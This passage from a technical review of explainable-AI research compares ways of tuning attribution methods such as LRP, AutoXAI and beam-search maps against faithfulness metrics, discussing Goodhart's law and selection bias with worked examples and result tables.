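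The table shows selected scores before and after canonization. LRP-α2β1 uses the rule with $\alpha = 2$ in the convolutional layers, while LRP-ε+ counts only positive contributions there. Both use roughly the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

| Network and explainer | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Mass accuracy (higher is better) | Complexity (higher is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Randomisation (lower is better) |
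|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, LRP-α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP-α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP-ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |

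Canonization helped DenseNet-121 most. Faithfulness doubled for Excitation Backprop and the maps became much more stable, but they also became more alike from class to class. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the maps focusing on the main object, which is the same whichever class LRP explains. That is plausible for photographs of a single object, but a map that depended too little on the class would get the same score.

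For EfficientNet-B0 with LRP-α2β1, canonization lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20. The drop was probably not specific to those images, because the supplement to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* shows similar drops on PASCAL VOC (0.18 to 0.11) and MS COCO (0.21 to 0.11). The researchers concluded that LRP-α2β1 is a poor choice for this network. Before canonization, however, it was the more faithful of the two LRP versions, so the best rule depended on whether the network had been canonized.

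The supplement also has an example of a bad map scoring well on a metric. On ImageNet, canonization worsened the complexity score of Excitation Backprop maps for DenseNet-161 from 0.86 to 0.61 but raised their faithfulness score from 0.05 to 0.30. The original maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little to do with the prediction. A search that maximised only the complexity score would have chosen them over the canonized maps.

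Using more metrics doesn't make the choice easier, because it can leave more options on the Pareto front. For EfficientNet-B0 there are six options, since each of three explainers can be applied to the original or the canonized network. On faithfulness and mass accuracy, LRP-ε+ with canonization dominates the other five. Adding robustness increases the number of options on the front to two, then adding randomisation increases it to four, and adding complexity increases it to five, leaving out only Excitation Backprop with canonization.

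### 2,592 versions of LRP

For the search itself, Pahde and colleagues used VGG-13, a network with ten convolutional layers, in a version with batch normalisation. They divided its layers into four groups: convolutional layers 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10, and the fully connected layers that make up the classifier. Each group had its own $\gamma$, with possible values of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. They tried every combination with and without canonization, which gives

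$$2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$$

configurations. They scored these on the same five properties: faithfulness, localisation, complexity, robustness and randomisation. They chose a plain grid because they wanted to show how much the settings matter rather than to find the best configuration efficiently.

No configuration was best on every metric, and the best configurations for different metrics produced visibly different maps. But a high $\gamma$ in the early layers made the maps less noisy and improved the scores for faithfulness, localisation and complexity. This is some evidence that the gain was not only in how the maps look, since region perturbation depends on the model's output. Less noise may also help simply because region perturbation ranks patches of pixels, and a smoother map may produce a steadier ranking.

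Robustness depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the early layers, and randomisation on $\gamma$ in the classifier. The results for the predefined explainers support the finding about randomisation. Excitation Backprop and LRP-ε+ treat convolutional layers in the same way and differ only in the classifier, where Excitation Backprop ignores negative contributions. On VGG-16 without canonization, Excitation Backprop had a randomisation score of 1.00, so its maps for different classes were practically identical, while LRP-ε+ scored 0.57. Yet Excitation Backprop had the higher rank accuracy, 0.70 against 0.69, so a search for the best rank accuracy would have chosen it over LRP-ε+.

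Canonization also changed which $\gamma$ was best for faithfulness in the early layers. Someone who tunes LRP on the original network and then canonizes it may therefore have to repeat the search.

The paper plots these results as averages. Each point fixes $\gamma$ for one group of layers and averages over all 216 combinations for the other three, separately for the original and canonized networks. Averages can hide interactions between groups, as in this invented example with two groups:

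| | Low $\gamma$ in group B | High $\gamma$ in group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low $\gamma$ in group A | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| High $\gamma$ in group A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.35 | |

On average, a high $\gamma$ scores better in group A and a low $\gamma$ scores better in group B, but that combination scores 0.50. The best combination, a low $\gamma$ in both groups, scores 0.90. Interactions like this are likely in LRP because each group of layers redistributes the relevance it receives from the group above. A flat line in the plot doesn't prove that a setting has no effect, since the setting could help in some combinations and hurt in others.

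The account of the search omits details that matter for tuning. It doesn't give the number of images or how much the best configuration improved on the predefined versions of LRP, and it mentions no held-out data or tests with people. It's also unclear whether the example maps come from VGG-16 or VGG-13, because their caption groups 13 convolutional layers, which matches VGG-16, whereas VGG-13 has only ten.

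The search is good evidence that LRP's settings affect different metrics in different ways. It doesn't show that a tuned version would keep its advantage on new images, which is especially important to check when that version was selected from thousands of trials. Pahde and colleagues also suggest using such a search to find LRP settings that reproduce the maps of a slower explainer such as SHAP.

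### Axolotls and the order of removal

A smaller search over LRP settings gives more detail on how the metric affects the result. In his master's thesis, *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bermúdez Schettino (2022) tested two recipes for assigning rules to layers, using a VGG-16 network and 50 photographs of axolotls. He tried 16 values for each of two settings, or 256 combinations per recipe. The first recipe used $\gamma$ in the earlier layers and $\varepsilon$ in the later ones. $\varepsilon$ is a constant in the denominator of the rule, and a larger value absorbs weak relevance. The second recipe used a separate $\gamma$ for each of two groups of layers.

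He scored the maps by pixel flipping on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, filling the gaps by inpainting. The best settings depended on whether he removed the most or the least relevant patches first:

| Recipe | Best settings, most relevant first | Best settings, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, then $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma \approx 0.27$, $\varepsilon \approx 1.0$ | $\gamma \approx 0.14$, $\varepsilon \approx 1.0$ |
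| Two values of $\gamma$ | 0.14 and 0.04 | 0.07 and 0.07 |

In both recipes, the best $\gamma$ for the earlier layers was about half as large when the least relevant patches were removed first. This makes sense because that test begins by removing evidence against the class, and a high $\gamma$ suppresses such evidence. When patches were removed in random order, the scores didn't vary with the LRP settings, as expected.

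The best $\varepsilon$ was the largest value in the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Bermúdez Schettino capped the range at 1 because scores in earlier trials levelled off above that. This limit also makes his results hard to compare with those of Pahde and colleagues, who tested $\gamma$ up to 10 on a different network with a different replacement value.

The search improved little on existing practice. The standard version of the first recipe sets both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.25, which came close to the best score and sometimes matched it. The optimised maps also looked much like the standard ones. Bermúdez Schettino concluded that no settings are best overall because the best ones depend on the metric. His results support that dependence, but they come from one network and one kind of animal.

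He reports running times of about 4 seconds for the LRP maps and 5 minutes for pixel flipping. If these times are for one combination of settings, a single grid of 256 combinations takes about 21 hours.

### Letting the user set the weights

Other researchers have built search tools that ask the user how much each metric should count. Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, present AutoXAI, which searches over explainers as well as their settings. The user chooses the question that the explanation should answer and gives each desired property a weight. The program selects suitable explainers and metrics, then runs a Bayesian search for each explainer to maximise

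$$A(\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q\big(m_q(\theta)\big)$$

where $c$ is the number of metrics, $m_q(\theta)$ is the score on metric $q$, and $w_q$ is its weight. The function $s_q$ puts the metrics on comparable scales, based on the scores so far.

In one test, a small neural network predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features, using data on 442 patients. In the imagined scenario, a physician wants explanations that are as faithful as possible but also stable and short. The weights were 2 for fidelity, measured by infidelity, 1 for robustness and ½ for compactness, measured by the number of features shown. Each search had 25 rounds. Some of the results, with higher scores better throughout, were:

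| Explainer | Features shown | Robustness | Fidelity | Compactness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | **1.023** |
| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |

The winner shows the physician a single feature and has the lowest fidelity of the three LIME options, even though fidelity had the largest weight. It won narrowly. If the weight on compactness drops from 0.50 to below 0.48, the three-feature explanation wins, and the five-feature one wins below 0.22. All three are on the Pareto front. Few users could say whether compactness should have a weight of 0.48 or 0.50, especially since the scaling depends on the scores the search has produced so far.

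Cugny and colleagues sensibly recommend that the physician look at explanations of different lengths before choosing one, but they didn't test this with physicians.

Reusing intermediate results and stopping each metric's calculation once its value settled also made the search much faster. These shortcuts cut the time to score LIME's robustness from 488 seconds to 1.2. The average score changed only from −70.7 to −67.6, but its standard deviation rose from 0.6 to 3.1. With noisier scores, the winning settings are more likely to have scored well by chance.

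Kriš and colleagues built o-MEGA on the same idea for models that match social media posts to claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Five people marked the words that justified each match, which left 512 usable pairs of posts and claims. The tool measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility by agreement with the marked words. With equal weights, the top three explainers were:

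| Explainer | Average of the two | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.819** | **0.675** | 0.963 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.797 | 0.627 | **0.967** |
| Gradient saliency | 0.794 | 0.621 | 0.966 |

Kriš and colleagues recommend occlusion as the best balance between technical accuracy and human understanding. Their ranking weighted faithfulness and plausibility equally, but plausibility largely decided it, because most explainers scored above 0.94 on faithfulness while plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. Gradient SHAP would overtake occlusion only if faithfulness got more than about 92% of the weight. A version of LRP designed for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, averaged only 0.641. Kriš and colleagues warn that it may confuse users despite being technically valid. That is a judgement about plausibility, because the tool never measured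 whether people understood the explanations.

### Is tuning possible without an agreed metric?

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) argues that "automatic hyperparameter tuning is not possible for explanations" because no single metric measures an explanation's overall quality. The researchers trained networks to detect damaged barley grains and found that the ranking of explainers changed with the metric.

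The claim is right that a search can't determine which settings are best *overall*, but taken literally it is wrong, since all the searches above ran and returned settings. A search finds the best settings for a metric or set of weights that someone has chosen, and in AutoXAI, changing one weight by 0.02 changed the winner. Choosing a mask doesn't avoid the problem. Tětková and colleagues point out that when a grain has lost part of its skin, an annotator could reasonably mark either the bare area or its edge. Tuning to that mask would build that choice into the explainer.

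They offer two ways to proceed. The first combines the rankings from several metrics into a single ranking for the dataset, which again requires deciding how much each metric counts. The second puts the maps from several explainers on a common scale and averages them. On many metrics the average map did better than a randomly chosen explainer. That is a weak baseline, but averaging is still a reasonable fallback for someone with no time to compare explainers.

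Another option is to leave the final choice to the user. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tested attribution methods on tabular data, found that none was best in all conditions. It recommends that automated machine-learning systems show users each method's measured faithfulness and let them choose, instead of setting one method by convention. A tool could do the same for settings by showing users the Pareto front with an example map for each point.

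## What happens when the map itself is optimised for the metric?

Someone who wants the highest possible score can search through all possible maps directly instead of tuning an explainer's settings. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers don't do this routinely. If a metric measures the quality of a map, the best map is the one with the highest score. It seems roundabout to design an explainer on other grounds and then check how well it scores.

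### Every metric defines an explainer

For a metric $m$ on which higher is better, a map $e^*$ *solves* the metric for an input $x$ if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every map } e$$

Returning the map that scores highest on a metric $m$ is itself an explainer. Any explainer $d$ also defines a metric, $-\lVert e - d(x) \rVert$, on which $d$ gets the top score. Coming first on some metric is therefore evidence for an explainer only if there is a separate reason to trust the metric.

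Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion already solves two published metrics. For text, occlusion removes one word at a time and scores each word by the resulting fall in output. The first metric, single deletion, is the rank correlation between a map's scores and these same falls, so occlusion's correlation is exactly 1. The second metric checks whether removing the map's top word changes the predicted class. Occlusion's top word causes the largest fall, so if removing any single word changes the prediction, removing this one should.

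That last step holds with two classes, where the prediction changes once the predicted class's probability drops below ½. With three classes it can fail. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one word gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the first class's probability falls but the prediction stays the same. Removing a different word instead gives 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, a smaller fall that does change the prediction. The experiments use a two-class model, so this problem doesn't affect them.

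A perfect score on these metrics has little value. In the earlier three-feature example, occlusion ranks feature 1 last. The deletion score is then 0.575 whichever way the other two features are ordered, compared with 0.475 for the best ranking and 0.600 for the worst. Zhou and Shah give the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". Removing any one adjective leaves two others, so none of them appears to matter.

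### Building a ranking word by word

Zhou and Shah chose comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the objective for their own search, and averaged both over every possible number of words instead of a few cutoffs. The model's output on the original text appears in both terms and cancels out, which leaves insertion minus deletion.

The sentences in their data have 19 words on average, and 19 words have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ rankings, far too many to try. But the score is a sum with one term per step, and the term for step $k$ depends only on the top $k$ words and their order. A program can therefore score the start of a ranking before filling in the rest. *Beam search* takes advantage of this:

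1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every partial ranking on the list by each unused word in turn.
3. Score each extension by the terms so far.
4. Keep the best $B$ extensions and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rankings include every word, then return the best one.

The three-feature example shows why it helps to keep more than one partial ranking. If the target is insertion alone and $B = 1$, the search starts with feature 1, which has the highest output on its own (0.6), and ends with a score of 0.575. With $B = 2$, the search also keeps feature 2. Adding feature 3 to feature 2 raises the output to 0.9, so the search ends with the ranking 2-3-1 and the best possible score, 0.600.

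Zhou and Shah used $B = 100$ to explain RoBERTa, a language model that someone had fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **0.740** | **0.020** | **0.720** |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
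| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search is also cheap. With $B = 1$ it still scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds, while LIME took 4.75 seconds.

In the table, beam search beats the other explainers on comprehensiveness and on sufficiency. Zhou and Shah take this to suggest that one map can be optimal on both, but a method can beat the other explainers without being optimal. In the three-feature example, no ranking is best on both deletion and insertion.

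### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A map optimised for one metric could fit that metric's particular formula and do badly on related metrics. It could also exploit weaknesses of the model, as an adversarial attack does. Zhou and Shah tested for both problems. Their results are mixed, although they concluded that their findings "largely dispel every concern".

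Among the other metrics, the optimised maps did best on the share of words that must be removed, most important first, before the prediction changes. They needed 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME. But this metric follows the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness. On single deletion, which is less closely related to the target, beam search scored 0.438, behind LIME at 0.527 and occlusion, which is guaranteed to score 1. The advantage therefore carried over to a metric closely related to the target but not to a less related one, which looks like a mild case of Goodhart's law.

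Random scores ranked first on another metric, which restores words from least to most important and checks whether the output rises steadily. A good map ranks words that count against the class lowest, so the metric restores them first and the output falls before it rises. A random order gives a steadier rise. Zhou and Shah reject the metric for this reason, which seems right.

One check for exploitation of the model was to add random noise to the rankings. A search through thousands of sentence fragments might find a word whose removal ruins the prediction in one fragment but matters in no other. Maps that relied on such accidents should score much worse when the order changes a little. With noise of about four places, the optimised maps had lost slightly more comprehensiveness than the others but were still ahead. This is decent evidence that the maps don't rely on isolated accidents, but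 it can't rule out a weakness that many fragments share, because the noisy rankings also produce fragments unlike anything in the training data.

In the most informative test, Zhou and Shah used planted features, as some image benchmarks do, instead of a perturbation metric. They gave the reviews random labels, then planted a feature that predicted the label: a single word, a whole sentence, or a pattern of small substitutions (for example, "a", "an" and "the" all became "a" for one label and "the" for the other). If a text contains $n$ planted words, precision is the share of them that the map ranks in its top $n$.

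| Planted text | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, in both classes | **1.00** | **1.00** | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| One sentence, in one class only | **0.92** | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| One sentence, in both classes | 0.67 | **0.72** | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Substitutions, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | **0.65** | 0.50 |

Beam search clearly does best in the second row, where the experiment matches the metric it targets. When only positive texts contain a planted sentence, deleting it produces a typical negative text. When both classes contain one, deleting it leaves a text with no planted sentence, which the model never saw in training. In that case, gradient saliency found slightly more of the planted words than beam search, although it was 0.50 worse on the target metric.

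Zhou and Shah point out that nobody can solve this kind of test by search. An explainer with access to the model can maximise any score computed from the model's outputs, but it has no access to the record of what the researchers planted, just as a classifier has no access to the test labels. Planted features are therefore a good check on optimised maps, but they cover only the kinds of evidence that researchers know how to plant.

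### Masks that break up into specks

A photograph offers many more ways to exploit the metric than a 19-word sentence does. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), Fong and Vedaldi used gradient descent to find a small mask marking a region whose removal lowers the class score. They warned that a mask free to vary from pixel to pixel can pick up artefacts, fine patterns that disrupt the network's output without covering anything recognisable. To avoid these, they penalised ragged masks and required each mask to work on slightly shifted copies of the image.

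A simple model shows how specks can score well. Suppose the class score is a sum over 10,000 pixels. A dog covers 1,000 of them, and each contributes 0.01. Half of the 9,000 background pixels contribute 0.01 each and half contribute −0.01, so the background cancels out and the total of 10 comes from the dog. But removing 1,000 of the positive background pixels lowers the score by 10, the same as removing the dog, so optimising which 1,000 pixels to remove doesn't favour the dog. Removing all 4,500 positive background pixels would lower the score by 45 without touching the dog.

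The specks accurately show what each pixel does in this model, so "artefact" is a slightly loaded word for them. Penalising ragged masks makes the result easier to read and harder to exploit, but it adds an assumption about what evidence looks like. Møller and colleagues suspect that this assumption suits some convolutional networks but hampers explanations of networks that cut the image into patches.

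### Random search against LIME

Hase and colleagues tested a version of this gradient search on text, adapted to remove or keep whole words. It performed worse than random search in all 20 comparisons in their main results.

Their experiment gave each explainer the same budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes through the model per explanation. Each explainer had to choose a set of words at each of four sizes, once for sufficiency and once for comprehensiveness. *Random search* draws sets at random and keeps the one with the best score. *Parallel local search*, their own method, runs ten searches side by side. Each starts from a random set, tries a neighbouring set that it hasn't tried before, and moves there only if the score improves.

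The table gives results in percentage points for BERT classifiers after counterfactual training, which exposes the model to partly erased text. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 15.4 | **14.2** | 75.3 | 84.6 | **86.2** |
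| BoolQ | −1.6 | −2.5 | **−3.5** | 36.3 | 31.6 | **47.8** |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | −12.7 | **−20.3** | 34.0 | 26.5 | **38.7** |
| FEVER | 0.4 | −1.2 | **−3.7** | 22.1 | 18.8 | **24.1** |
| MultiRC | −5.9 | −6.0 | **−9.8** | **28.6** | 22.2 | 27.0 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. When normally trained models were included, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons, even though LIME fits a linear model to estimate each word's importance and random search uses only the metric's score.

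LIME is at a disadvantage partly because it has to take its sets of every size from one ranking, whereas a search can pick unrelated sets. In the three-feature example, the best single feature is 1 and the best pair is 2 and 3. A search can return both answers, but no single ranking can. However, parallel local search produces up to eight different sets of words for one text rather than a single map that a person could look at.

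Counterfactual training lowered this search's comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 72.8 to 47.8, and it had also lowered random search's. Hase and colleagues still recommend using the search on counterfactually trained models, and think people should be comfortable optimising the two metrics on those models. But they scored each search on the quantity it had optimised, so the experiment doesn't test whether the metrics become worse measures of quality when they are optimised, as Goodhart's law predicts.

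### A network trained on the curve

Running a new search for every photograph is slow, so Møller and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce high-scoring maps in a single pass. Ra-NEM takes the classifier's internal representations of an image as input and outputs a score for each pixel.

The training target is the area under the insertion curve. Computing the whole curve would take tens of thousands of runs per image, so the researchers estimate the area instead. For each image, they draw six values of $k$ at random. For each value, they keep the top $k$ pixels, replace the rest and record the probability of the original class. The average of this probability over all possible values of $k$ is the area.

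Gradient descent can't optimise the choice of the top $k$ pixels directly, because a small change in a pixel's score usually leaves the selection unchanged and occasionally swaps one pixel for another. Ra-NEM therefore adds random noise to the scores before picking the top $k$, so that a higher score makes a pixel more likely, but not certain, to be selected. It also treats the cutoff as gradual when computing gradients, although the classifier always receives an image in which each pixel is either fully present or fully replaced.

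Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score. IBA adds noise to limit the information that passes through from each part of the image. NEMt is an earlier masking network, and Smooth Pixel Mask is the explainer from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*.

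| Explainer | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.607** | **0.468** | 0.395 | **0.506** | **0.494** |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | **0.532** | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
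| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

IBA's average leaves out the ViT. On the other three networks Ra-NEM averages 0.490, so it keeps its lead.

Ra-NEM comes first on three networks but only fifth on VGG16, so training for the metric doesn't guarantee the best score on it. Møller and colleagues offer a likely reason. After training, Ra-NEM predicts where the important pixels are without checking its prediction against the classifier's output for that image, while RISE tests thousands of masks on each image. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ResNet50 is also uncertain. It is the only difference on that network that Møller and colleagues don't report as statistically significant, and when they repeated the training five times, the scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all below the published 0.607.

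Ra-NEM gains little from training with the same kinds of replacement values as the test. It trains with black, blurred and noisy values, and the test uses black for deletion and a blur for insertion. A version trained with noise alone scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 for the full version. Changing the replacement value in the test mattered more. With black for both curves, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 on ConvNeXt and RISE scored 0.267. With a blur for both, its lead was smaller, at 0.261 to 0.198.

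A misleading table in the paper compares Ra-NEM with gradient methods before and after a filter that removes fine-grained noise from the gradients. Its caption gives the network as ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores for Integrated Gradients (0.374), a gradient version of SHAP (0.343) and gradient saliency (0.294) are averages over all four networks. Their ResNet50 scores, given elsewhere in the paper, are 0.397, 0.389 and 0.396. Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 is for ResNet50 alone, so the table overstates its lead over the unfiltered methods, though it would still lead by at least 0.21. It is also unclear which network the filtered scores are for. If they are for ResNet50, the filter lowered gradient saliency's score from 0.396 to 0.308 instead of raising it from 0.294.

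Ra-NEM also did well on metrics it wasn't trained to optimise. On ResNet50, the prediction changed after 16.8% of the image was removed using its maps, against 24.2% for RISE, though this metric is also closely related to the deletion curve. Ra-NEM's maps also changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, but so would the maps of a network that outlined objects using the classifier's internal representations. The test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Ra-NEM hasn't simply learned to outline objects.

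### Are the best sets nested?

Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of pixels at every size, provided the best set of each size contains the best set one size smaller. The three-feature example breaks this condition because the best pair, 2 and 3, doesn't contain the best single feature, 1. The ranking with the largest area is 2-3-1. It gives the best pair, but its top feature is 2, which gives an output of 0.5 on its own, while feature 1 would give 0.6.

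They concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but reply that any explainer giving a single ranked map has the same limitation. This is a fair defence of Ra-NEM, but it also counts against the idea that a perfect ranking would show what matters most.

The claim that the result carries over to deletion is less convincing. In their formula, the deletion curve removes the *least* important pixels first, so it is the insertion curve read backwards. The usual deletion curve removes the most important pixels first, and in the three-feature example the ordering that scores best on it is 2-1-3. Ra-NEM's training loss likewise keeps the top pixels and never removes them.

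### One best map for ten metrics?

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a much bolder claim, that one map can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including deletion, insertion, region perturbation and faithfulness correlation.

The proof supposes that there is a map $s^*$ with a special property. Take any collection of feature sets, add up the scores in each set, and correlate the totals with the falls in output when each set is removed. No other map gives a higher correlation, whichever collection is chosen. The argument then runs as follows:

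1. Take two sets, $A$ and $B$. If $A$ had the larger total but removing $B$ did more damage, another map could put the totals in the right order and get a higher correlation on this pair. So a larger total always means at least as much damage.
2. The top $k$ features have the largest total of any $k$ features, so removing them does the most damage.
3. This is true for every $k$, so the ranking has the lowest possible deletion curve at every step.
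4. Insertion in the same order leaves out the lowest-scoring features at each step. Their total is as small as possible, so leaving them out does the least damage and the insertion curve is as high as possible.

The steps hold together if $s^*$ exists, but Guo and colleagues never show that it does. In the three-feature example it doesn't. Removing feature 2 lowers the output by 0.3 and removing feature 1 lowers it by 0.1, so step 1 requires

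$$s_2 > s_1$$

Removing features 1 and 3 lowers the output by 0.5, and removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 0.4, which requires

$$s_1 + s_3 > s_2 + s_3, \quad\text{and so}\quad s_1 > s_2$$

No map can satisfy both, so the theorem is true for this model but has nothing to apply to. Step 4 also requires the same replacement value for both curves, whereas the original deletion and insertion metrics use different ones.

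A map like $s^*$ can exist when the output depends only on a sum of separate contributions, as in a logistic regression where every feature counts in favour of the class. Interactions between features rule it out, and they also make the metrics disagree. By assuming that such a map exists, the theorem therefore excludes the problem it is meant to solve. Guo and colleagues also rewrite infidelity as a correlation, which removes its check on the scale of the scores and gives it the same formula as another metric on their list.

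Their experiments don't seem to show a universal optimum either. They first train a transformer to imitate maps from existing explainers, excluding near-duplicates and any map that scored badly on one of the ten metrics. They then gradually shift the training towards the correlation in the proof. Over 12 tasks with images, text and tables, DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten and tied for the best in two. But its average rank over the ten metrics was 4.4 out of 15 methods on ImageNet photographs with DeiT, a vision transformer. A map that was optimal on every metric would have an average rank of 1. Some of the competing methods were also weak, since LIME and Kernel SHAP had only ten altered copies of each input.

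Without the imitation stage, the method performs much worse. On the same ImageNet task, the correlation target alone gave a deletion score of 0.380 (lower is better), compared with 0.185 for imitation alone and 0.127 for the two combined. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result to trouble early in optimisation. Even the combined version reached a faithfulness correlation of only 0.026, out of a possible 1. A score this low would be expected if no single map can order the effects of removal, but imperfect training could also produce it.

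Once trained, DeepFaith generates maps without using the classifier. Replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers would therefore leave the maps unchanged, so DeepFaith would fail the model randomisation test.

### Adding one region at a time

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) returns to searching separately for each image, but divides the image into far fewer regions. Its method, LIMA, usually cuts a photograph into 49 regions of similar colour and ranks them by *greedy search*, which repeatedly adds the region that improves the score most.

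An earlier version of the method relied on *submodularity*, a formal property of diminishing returns. A score $F$ is submodular if adding a region $\alpha$ to a small set $A$ helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set $B$ that contains $A$:

$$F(A \cup \{\alpha\}) - F(A) \ \ge\ F(B \cup \{\alpha\}) - F(B)$$

Chen and colleagues no longer assume this, because parts of an image can reinforce one another. The three-feature example violates the assumption, since feature 3 adds 0.2 to an empty input but 0.4 once feature 2 is present. Without this property, greedy search is not guaranteed to get close to the best ranking. In the example, it would start with feature 1 and miss the best insertion score, as beam search did with $B = 1$.

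To save time, LIMA builds the ranking from both ends. While searching for the best region to add at the top, it records the eight that looked least useful and puts one of them at the bottom. Ranking 49 regions this way takes 805 evaluations of the score instead of 1,225.

The score it maximises is a weighted sum of four terms. The term with the largest weight, 20, measures how closely the network's representation of the selected regions matches the target class, which resembles insertion. Another, with a weight of 5, measures how much the match worsens when those regions are removed, which resembles deletion. Two small terms reward confident predictions and variety among the regions. The confidence term is supposed to keep the altered images close to normal ones, but it is a doubtful check because Picard and colleagues found networks making confident predictions for images filled entirely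 with a replacement value.

The results for a ResNet-101 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs follow the weights. (μFidelity correlates a map's scores with the fall in output when features are removed.)

| Explainer | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | **0.654** | 0.057 | 0.420 |
| RISE | 0.492 | 0.110 | 0.383 |
| HSIC | 0.445 | 0.087 | **0.581** |
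| Gradient saliency | 0.261 | 0.115 | 0.456 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | **0.052** | 0.182 |

LIMA leads by a wide margin on insertion, comes just behind Integrated Gradients on deletion, and trails HSIC and gradient saliency on μFidelity. It leads on all three metrics for some other networks, including the transformer version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

Chen and colleagues argue that objective faithfulness metrics, rather than people, should judge attribution maps. They support this with a photograph of a clownfish and the model LanguageBind. HSIC's map marked the fish, but the model did not respond positively when those regions were revealed. LIMA's map marked the fish and some of the background, and the model then recognised the fish. They read this as a gap between human and machine perception. They may be right, since a network could well rely on the reef,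 as the boat classifier relied on water. But both the search and the test show the selected regions against black, so the background may have helped only by making the picture less unusual. Repeating the search with a different replacement value would help distinguish these explanations.

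## Does a gain from tuning survive new images and equally tuned rivals?

A search over explainer settings keeps the setting that scored best on a sample of images. That score depends partly on how good the setting is and partly on how well it happened to suit those images. Picking the highest score favours settings that happened to suit the sample, so the winner's score tends to be too high. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this *selection-induced bias* and notes that it arises even when every candidate's score was unbiased before the choice.

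### How much of the best score is luck?

Suppose that a setting's score varies from image to image with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its average over $m$ images then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If $K$ settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the best one will appear to beat the average setting by about

$$c_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 2,592 settings, the size of the LRP grid that Pahde and colleagues searched, $c_K$ is about 3.5. The table shows the apparent gain when $\sigma = 0.2$.

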